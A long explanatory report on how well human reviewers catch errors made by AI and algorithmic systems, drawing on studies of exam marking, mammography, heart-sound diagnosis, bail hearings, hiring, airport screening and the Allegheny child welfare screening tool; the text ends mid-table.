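It might be reasonable for a school to set k at 2 if the machine mostly fails students who should pass, while the teacher's wrongful overrides mostly pass students who should fail. Disliking machine errors isn't enough of a reason, since a student who wrongly fails is equally badly off whether the machine or the teacher made the mistake.

Weighting errors by their direction, regardless of who made them, is usually safer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) does this for bail decisions. One error is to demand money from someone who would have behaved well without it, and the other is to release someone who goes on to offend. The paper also identifies the weights for which one arrangement is clearly better than the other, so that readers can apply their own values. This is a useful precaution, because a school that chose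 its weight after seeing the results could get either verdict by picking 1.4 or 1.5.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

With pass or fail, a teacher who rejects a wrong mark automatically gives the right one. With marks out of 20, she may see that a 9 is too low and change it to 11 when the script deserved 14. Her catch rate is then the product of two others:

c = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors corrected

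If she notices 60% of the 50 wrong marks and corrects two thirds of those, c is again 0.40. She has corrected 20 marks, changed ten to another wrong mark and missed 20. She might need more time to catch the 20 she missed, and a clearer marking scheme or a colleague's opinion to correct the other ten. A "not sure" button would let her flag a mark she thinks is wrong without guessing the right one, and would let the school measure noticing separately from correcting.

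Overriding is also riskier when there are more possible answers, because a reviewer who changes a wrong mark may replace it with another wrong one, while changing a correct mark always introduces an error.

The teacher gets no credit in the two-by-two table for moving a mark from 9 to 12 when it should be 14, although the student is better off. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of how people use language models' advice, counts a switch to a less wrong answer as good reliance when the task is to estimate a number. In its multiple-choice task, taken from a law school admission test, every wrong option is equally wrong. Exam marks are more like the estimates, so a school should probably also measure the average distance between the final marks and the correct ones.

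### Better than the machine, or no worse than the person?

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two standards for successful oversight. One is that the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone. The other is that they do no worse than the person would unassisted.

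Their own experiment shows how different these standards are. They asked 48 physicians, including final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The system got 90% of the first ten recordings right, then 60%, 50% and finally none. On the first ten, participants failed the first standard because they were right only about 81% of the time. On the rest, they passed the first standard by doing better than the system, but failed the second because they did worse than participants who had answered before seeing its recommendation.

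The machine was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so the participants' 58% accuracy there was also their catch rate. The first standard was easy to pass on these recordings, because a single right answer would have been enough.

Reviewed marks can also pass the second standard and fail the first, as they would at 94.15% if the teacher in the example got 92% of the scripts right by herself. A school that already releases machine marks unchecked needs the first standard to decide whether to add a reviewer. A school that is replacing marking by hand needs the second to make sure that students don't end up worse off. Complementarity is more demanding than either standard, and Gaube and colleagues treat it as the highest level of effective oversight.

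### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these calculations require knowing which judgements were right. According to Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), senior examiners for exam boards in England agree on a "definitive" mark for selected answers, and on how far another examiner's mark may differ from it.

Many other decisions have a true answer, but whether people discover it depends on what they decided. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome becomes known only if a person decides the call needs investigating.

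Suppose a machine recommends ignoring 50 calls about children who are in real danger, and reviewers override it on 20 of them. Social workers visit those 20 families and confirm the danger, but nobody visits the other 30. Unless the agency learns of the danger to those other children some other way, it will record 20 caught errors and no missed ones, so the catch rate will appear to be 100% when it is really 40%.

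Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy can be misleading if only selected patients get the definitive test.

The agency could try to estimate the danger in the ignored calls by looking at similar calls that led to a visit. But if reviewers acted on something that isn't in the records, such as a caller's tone of voice, the calls may not be similar. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same difficulty for judges, who may observe things missing from the algorithm's data.

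### Why agreement and override counts prove little

When organisations don't know the right answers, they often measure the rate at which people agree with the machine instead. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases.

A high agreement rate doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, or even whether they help. The teacher in the pass-or-fail example changes 48.5 of the 1,000 marks and a perfect reviewer would change 50, so both agree with the machine about 95% of the time, even though the teacher makes the marks worse and the perfect reviewer would make them all correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagreed with the machine changed their answer to match it. This has the same weakness,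 because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike.

Researchers can learn more if they record a person's own answer before she sees the machine's and also know the right one. They can then count how often she kept her answer when she was right and the machine was wrong. Suppose the teacher, working alone, would have correctly marked 30 of the 50 scripts the machine got wrong, and she keeps 20 of those marks. She scores 67% on this measure, although her catch rate is only 40%. Together, the two figures show that she got ten scripts wrong by giving way to the machine and would have got the other 20 wrong anyway. However, asking for her own answer first also changes how she reviews.

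Checking whether overrides were correct is much more useful than counting them. Review affects accuracy only through the marks that the teacher changes, so a panel could check only those 48 or 49 scripts. It would find about 20 good changes and 28 or 29 bad ones, enough to show that the machine's marks would have been more accurate without the teacher's changes. Organisations that follow the ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, already log overrides and the reasons for them, so they know which cases to check.

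The catch rate is harder to measure, because the panel also has to find the errors that the teacher missed. She missed 30 among the roughly 950 marks she accepted, so a random sample of 100 of those marks would contain only about three.

### Seeded errors

A cheaper way to find missed errors is to plant some. English exam boards test their markers in a similar way, by slipping answers with agreed marks, or "seeds", into an examiner's work at times she can't predict. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains that she doesn't see the agreed mark, and that her own mark for the seed doesn't affect the student's result. If her mark is far off, the board may stop her from marking until she has retrained, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a guide for the public.

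This tests how well a teacher marks from scratch. To test review, the board would have to show her a wrong machine mark beside the answer and see whether she changes it. It would also need to include some seeded answers with correct machine marks, to measure how often she changes a correct mark to a wrong one.

Airports have used seeded errors on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was fictional. If it was, she examines the X-ray again without it. The system records every fictional threat she finds or misses.

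Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at a European airport to find out how many each officer needed before her score reflected skill more than luck. About 100 were enough for a rough indication, as long as the images weren't too easy. Officers needed an average of 214 to reach the reliability recommended when a score affects someone's job. If a school planted errors at the airport's rate of about 3% and needed a similar number, each teacher would have to review more than 7,000 scripts. Most schools could therefore measure their teachers only as a group.

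A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If n is the number of seeds, the 95% margin of error on the catch rate is roughly:

1.96 × √(c(1 − c) ÷ n)

A teacher who catches nine of 20 seeded errors has an estimated catch rate of 45%, plus or minus 22 percentage points. If the teacher catches 45 of 100, the margin shrinks to about ten points.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the officers. Officers who found more of the projected threats also did better in these tests. But officers found a larger share of the projected threats than of the smuggled items, so a 90% score doesn't mean that an officer catches 90% of real threats.

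One possible reason is that some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Their model suggests that removing the badly aligned images would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A school might have more trouble making its planted errors realistic. If it plants crude errors, such as a zero for a full page of good work, it will learn little about whether teachers notice undeserved credit for a keyword. Real errors from earlier exams would work better.

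The airport data also lacked a usable false alarm rate. The system recorded only the total number of other bags officers rejected, many of them for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles. Buser and colleagues therefore had the equivalent of c but not w, and the 1,000 scripts show why both are necessary. Some airports' systems can instead show complete images of harmless bags, which would let those airports measure both.

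AI companies could use similar tests on the staff who check their AI agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies measure how reliably these reviewers catch what automated monitors miss, and notes that no one has published a comparable test of such reviewers.

### Randomised comparisons

Seeded errors measure how well people review, but they don't show whether the machine's advice makes people's decisions better or worse. To test that, researchers can show people the advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk score for a random selection of the people arrested.

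Randomisation also gets around much of the selective labels problem. Imagine 1,000 hearings with the score and 1,000 without it:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and behaved well | 700 | 720 |
| Released without bail and offended | 100 | 110 |
| Had to pay bail | 200 | 170 |

Nobody knows how many of those who had to pay would have behaved well anyway. But because chance decided who went into which group, the total number of people who would behave well if released should be about the same in both. If it is 850, judges demanded bail unnecessarily from 150 people without the score and 130 with it. If it is 800, the numbers are 100 and 80. Either way there are 20 fewer unnecessary demands with the score, alongside ten more releases that went wrong. So the score reduces the total number of errors by ten, although the total itself remains unknown.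 It would no longer be an improvement if a bad release counted more than twice as much as an unnecessary demand for bail. (In the real trial, the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions.)

The method works only if the people arrested behave the same whether or not the judge saw a score, so they shouldn't be told whether the judge saw one. It also assumes that scores in earlier cases don't influence the judge in later ones. That is harder to guarantee, since a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may start to judge cases by the formula's criteria. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only each person's first arrest.

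Their design tests the second of the two standards, whether people with the machine do at least as well as people without it. Because no group of cases was decided by the machine alone, the data give only a range of possible answers on the first standard.

A school could run a simpler version by hiding the machine's marks on a random half of the scripts. Teachers would mark those scripts themselves and review the machine's marks on the rest. Before any student received a result, a panel would mark a sample from each half without knowing which half each script came from.

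## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors in experiments?

In most experiments, reviewers catch some of a machine's errors but miss many others. They also change some of its right answers to wrong ones, so a person reviewing a good machine is often less accurate than the machine alone. Reviewers are usually still more accurate than they would be without the machine, and many studies report only this more favorable comparison.

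### Does a person improve on the machine?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input first and a person made the final decision, which is roughly a reviewer's position.

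To compare such different experiments, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary (the standard deviation). If teachers' accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a drop of about 2.3 points.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Tasks | g |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever did better alone | All | −0.23 |
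| | Decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list | −0.27 |
| | Creation, such as writing a text | +0.19 |
| | Tasks the AI did better alone | −0.54 |
| | Tasks people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The person alone | All | +0.64 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the gain for those tasks could be chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. The +0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish a study if people did better with the AI than without it, but didn't correct for this bias.

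AI can help people a lot even when the pair still does worse than the better partner alone. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, shows how. Participants interpreted X-rays, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects held steady, the AI would raise their average accuracy as long as it was right in more than about 26% of cases. Average accuracy can therefore improve a lot while people get worse on the cases the AI gets wrong, which is where a reviewer is supposed to help.

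The two rows on who did better alone contain the most important result for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. People alone were right about which hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That explanation is plausible, but it is bad news for human review, since organisations mostly want to automate the tasks that machines do better.

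Later syntheses found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, estimates an effect of −0.35 for human-AI pairs relative to the better partner. Its margin of error overlaps heavily with that of the older figure, so the difference doesn't show that pairs have become worse, but there is no sign that newer systems have solved the problem. In medicine, Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies and found, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that clinicians working with a language model did not always beat the model alone.

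These are averages over very different experiments. Almost 98% of the variation in Vaccaro and colleagues' results came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so a particular hospital or school could do much better or worse than −0.23. The averages also don't show how many errors people catch. The teacher in the earlier example caught 40% of the errors and still lowered accuracy. To measure the catch rate, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the machine was wrong.

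### A machine that gets steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues did this in the heart-sound experiment from the previous section. Of their 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors still under supervision and 11 were experienced physicians. All learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But its accuracy fell in four stages, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 0% on the last ten.

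Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half had to classify the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes reviewers think for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% on the first ten recordings to 58.33% on the last ten, as the machine's accuracy fell too. The recordings didn't seem to get harder, because people who judged them before seeing the machine's advice were about as accurate in their initial answers at the end as at the beginning. The machine's bad advice evidently led people away from right answers.

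Reviewers caught 58% of the machine's errors on the last ten recordings. They would have caught half by ignoring the machine and tossing a coin, because the only possible answers were normal and abnormal.

Participants also rejected right answers while the machine was working well. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, and they were right on about 8.1 on average. They must have rejected about 10% of its right answers if nobody caught its single error, and about 21% if everybody did. If the machine were nearly always right, reviewers who rejected right answers at either rate would make the final judgements much less accurate than the machine's own.

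Most participants did not realise that the machine was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though its accuracy had dropped from 90% to 0%. A system that gets every yes-or-no question wrong is still informative to people who notice, because they can do the opposite of what it recommends.

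Judging first did not help overall. On the last ten recordings, the participants who did so were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. It would be rash to conclude that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the standard error of that gap is about seven points, so a gap of 12.5 could plausibly be chance. A test across all four stages did find that the two groups' scores changed differently, but the experiment mainly shows that an independent first judgement is no guarantee. People can form a correct view and then abandon it. (A later section covers other tests of cognitive forcing.)

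The experiment has several limitations. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves, and the accuracy of real systems rarely falls from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. Every participant went through the four stages in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later results, although the steady accuracy of the initial answers counts against tiredness. In the final stage, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the bad advice. But participants who judged first had the same mismatch before the recommendation appeared, so it alone can't explain why their answers got worse afterwards. Participants also had only a recording and a few details such as age group and sex, whereas a doctor in a clinic would have a patient to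 examine.

### How often do doctors accept wrong advice?

The best-known earlier result comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to suggestions they believe come from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

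| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect a catch rate, and even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors. The advice didn't come from a real AI, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from one. That is a reasonable way to study reviewers, but real errors might be easier or harder to spot than the ones the researchers chose.

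A later mammography experiment found a similar drop for a more dangerous error, when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians diagnosed autism correctly 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though on average they trusted these less than the right ones.

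Such figures can exaggerate the machine's influence. Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too, so some of the doctors who gave a wrong answer would have done so unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* provides the missing comparison. Physicians saw the AI's suggested diagnosis in some consultations, while in others the AI produced one without showing it to them. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if they could see it and 19 of 47 (40.4%) if they couldn't.

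The 16-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that seeing the wrong suggestions did any harm. But it isn't much reassurance about human review either. If a physician would make the machine's mistake by herself in two cases out of five, she can't be relied on to catch it, and telling her to be sceptical of the machine wouldn't help in those cases.

Reviewers who suspect an error can't always correct it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested selective review by giving people only the 122 questions on which the AI was least confident, 76 of which it had got wrong. With one form of assistance, they adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart a little. But when they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9%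 of the time. Selecting questions by low confidence did identify ones where the AI needed help, but most of them were also too hard for the reviewers.

### Would a teacher correct a colleague more readily?

People who overlook a machine's mistakes might be reluctant to overrule anyone, whether a person or a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise with an incorrect suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and then gave the mark she thought it deserved. Teachers were randomly assigned to read that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

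Chance also determined whether the suggested mark was too low or too high. Every exercise had five parts, and the teacher had a list of which were correct. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too low. In the lenient version, one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the same 5 was too high.

The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap:

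gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the harsh 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1, and one who gives the fair 8 has a gap of 0. The average gaps were:

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Gap when a colleague gave the 5 | Gap when an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, the gap was 22% (0.30 points) larger under the AI label in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers, such as age, subject and county. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The margin of error on the adjusted effect runs from roughly 8% to 36%, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain and is only a fraction of a mark out of ten.

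For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference. That estimate is very imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues also compared the two directions in a single model and found that the label's effect did differ between them. Teachers seem to give a machine more benefit of the doubt than a colleague when it is strict. (The reasons belong to a later section, but the teachers' opinion of the grader's ability seems to matter.)

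The label matters less than how much of the error remained after review. The suggested mark was three points off, and the list of correct parts made it easy to work out the right one, but the average reviewed mark was still between 1.4 and 1.9 points off. Teachers removed roughly half of the harsh error and less than 40% of the lenient one, whoever had supposedly made it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect disagreement about what mark is fair, since a teacher might want to give a weak student something for effort. No group marked the exercise without seeing a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to the suggested 5.

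If the pattern holds in real marking, overgenerous marks would be the hardest to get rid of, because teachers corrected them less fully and students don't appeal against them.

The task was easier than real marking because teachers didn't have to find out which answers were wrong. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment isolates people's willingness to overrule a mark and leaves out the uncertainty, time pressure and fatigue of real marking. The experiment was also a short online survey, which half the teachers finished in about seven minutes, and no student's grade depended on the answer. A teacher might try harder for one of her own students, but she would also have to read the script to find any errors.

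### Adjusting a forecast

Forecasts are harder to review than marks and diagnoses, which usually contain some evidence of whether they are right, because the outcome of a forecast lies in the future. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to estimate the percentile that American high school students had reached in a national maths test, meaning the percentage of test-takers who scored lower. For each student, participants saw a profile of nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background.

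Participants could choose to get suggested estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose suggestions that were almost identical across the two sources, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. In one group, the suggestion automatically became the participant's answer, while participants in the other group could adjust it first. Participants earned more money for accurate answers but got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment.

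Participants who could adjust the suggestions did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply accepting them. But their answers were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without. Participants changed the model's suggestions as often as the other person's, but by slightly smaller amounts. This resembles the teachers' deference to harsh machine marks, and the label again had a small effect.

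Participants also tended to adjust the least accurate suggestions less often and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova classed a suggestion as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles off. Participants adjusted 60% of these, by 9.6 percentiles on average, and 64% of the other suggestions, by 11.3 on average. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed to act as an emergency brake.

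That conclusion is fair for this task, but reviewers had almost no chance of improving on the model because they had the same nine facts. If a student's profile suggested average results but she was brilliant at maths, nothing on the screen would have shown it. A maths teacher who knew her could easily have corrected the estimate. So the experiment supports a narrower, practical conclusion that reviewers who have only the machine's inputs, and no special skill at interpreting them, probably shouldn't adjust its forecasts.

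### Biased advice in hiring and lending

People do not always follow machines too readily. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose one applicant from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

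A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told both advised groups which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

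The professionals largely ignored both systems. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Researchers call this underreliance. The professionals were also no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one.

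The generic AI's bias affected people's choices even though they paid so little attention to the AI. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. So people can reject much of an AI's good advice and still absorb its bias. A small, consistent bias can change who gets hired over thousands of choices, even if it rarely decides any single case.

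This type of error is especially hard for a reviewer to catch. A wrong diagnosis is an error in the individual case, but choosing a man over a woman may be reasonable in any particular pair. The bias shows only in the totals, which someone deciding one case at a time doesn't see. The explicit warning didn't make people rely less on the biased system, which is a reason to expect less from the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of over-reliance.

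The professionals also had biases. Their choices reflected their stated preferences for men or women, and for Italians or Germans, just as much when they used either AI as when they used none. A reviewer in this experiment could therefore make a fair system's results less fair. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers who look at one case at a time, but it did not test reviewers who monitor totals across cases.

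### Do experts catch more?

In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced. In the radiography experiment, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points when the AI was wrong, a larger drop than other participants had. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes studies in which experts and people more confident in their own ability were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

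But experience made no difference to the results for heart sounds. That may be because only 48 people took part, 11 of them experienced physicians, or because few doctors of any age are very good at classifying recorded heart sounds (on average, participants rated their own ability at the middle of the scale). Among the Greek teachers, the extra deference to harsh machine marks was clearest in those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the margins of error for some of the groups overlap. Still, a school shouldn't assume that the teacher most confident with technology will be the best at checking a machine's marks.

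Being good at the specific task seems to help, as the bird and hotel experiments suggest, but a job title is at best a rough guide to that skill. Specialists can also rely too little on the machine's advice. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, cited in the nurses' study, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice but made little use of either. They would presumably let few of the machine's errors through but also ignore much of its good advice.

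This partly explains why some experiments find overreliance and others underreliance. Dermatologists who are confident in their own judgement, or managers who have strong views about candidates, have their own opinion to weigh against the machine's answer, while an inexperienced radiologist looking at an ambiguous mammogram has much less to go on. Both patterns also appeared in the heart-sound study, where participants rejected good advice at the beginning and accepted bad advice at the end.

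### How closely do these tasks resemble real review?

Reviewers caught some of the machine's errors in nearly every experiment, but they never caught nearly all of them. Because the experiments cover different countries, professions and kinds of error, this general pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the laboratory. The individual catch rates are less likely to carry over to practice. A hospital's radiologists, for example, may catch more or less than 45.5% of its system's errors.

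The machine was wrong much more often in the experiments than it is for the teacher reviewing 1,000 scripts. It erred on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, half of the heart sounds and every Greek exercise. The teacher meets an error only once in ten or 20 scripts, and she has to stay alert for days instead of an hour. In this respect the experiments probably make reviewers look better than they are, since people more easily stay suspicious of a machine that is often wrong. Schlicker and colleagues also expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in real clinics.

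Other differences make reviewers look worse. Participants in an online experiment have little to lose by being careless, while a doctor who misses a cancer is accountable to the patient. Researchers also usually remove the extra information that could make a person useful, such as a conversation with the patient or the payslips in a benefits case, so that they can compare people and machines fairly. Most of these experiments therefore test whether people can make better judgements than a machine from the same data, which is the version of the job in which reviewers are least likely to succeed.

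Laboratory participants also rarely get a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. In a typical study, people did about 30 cases in a single session without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included any conditions with such feedback.

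Measured against the better partner, the pair did somewhat better when people got feedback (g = +0.12) than when they did not (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, with a g of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, although the first figure rests on only 24 results. Perhaps people can use an explanation only once they have learned which explanations to believe. But none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do vary it.

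They argue that the existing research is too pessimistic about what people and machines could achieve together. They may well be right, but many real reviewers work under the same conditions as the participants who got no feedback. A teacher who approves a wrong mark seldom hears about it, and a caseworker who ignores a call about a child in danger may never learn what happened. Some of the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment complained in interviews that they had no way of knowing whether their own decisions or the AI's had been any good. The airport officers do get feedback, because their screens show them at once when they have found a planted threat.

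## Does human review work in courts, clinics and public agencies?

Human review has worked fairly well in some institutions and hardly at all in others. Call screeners at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania often did not follow risk scores that were wrong, but most bail judges in one American city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Field studies seldom measure how often reviewers catch errors, because institutions rarely know which of the machine's judgements were wrong. However, the people in these studies were making real decisions about families, defendants and patients, often over several years.

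### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

When someone reports that a child in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, may be neglected, a call screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version used county records, such as past welfare cases and criminal history, to predict whether the child would enter foster care or whether someone would report the child again. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the investigation as mandatory, but a supervisor could override the flag.

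Some of the early scores were wrong because a software fault made database queries return zero, which left parts of a family's history out of the calculation. The effect was much like that of deliberately seeded errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score shown on screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports.

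| On the screen | With correct data | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | With or without a flag | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | No flag | 57% |

Among families with the same middling score on the screen, staff investigated about twice as often when that score was too low. If they had simply followed the screen, the rates would have been the same. Among families who should have had a mandatory flag, the displayed score barely affected how often staff investigated, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

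Later visits suggest that these decisions were good. A different social worker visits each family and decides whether it needs help from the agency. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The staff handled inflated scores less well. They still investigated 57% of the families with a false mandatory flag, and they reacted clearly to inflated scores only at the top of the scale. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. But screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged case, and they may also worry more about ignoring a child in danger than about troubling a family needlessly.

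In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, the "correct" score is also just the score the tool would have calculated from the right data. The study shows that people can make up for missing data, but not that they notice when the model has all the data and still scores a family wrongly.

The screeners had heard the call, could look up the records that the tool had lost, and had experience of deciding without a score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) adds that a screener made her own recommendation before she ran the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these advantages mattered, because they were studying decisions the county had already made.

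The screeners apparently made up for the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found it if the screen had shown the data behind each score, though they might also have trusted that summary and stopped checking the records. The county confirmed to the Associated Press that, for more than two years, the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). As with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt, good decisions in individual cases did not fix the system.

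### Do the workers make the tool fairer?

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. It would then have investigated 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. In the decisions workers made using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

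The county objected that the data contained errors, such as one identity number covering several children, and supplied a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
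|---|---|---|---|
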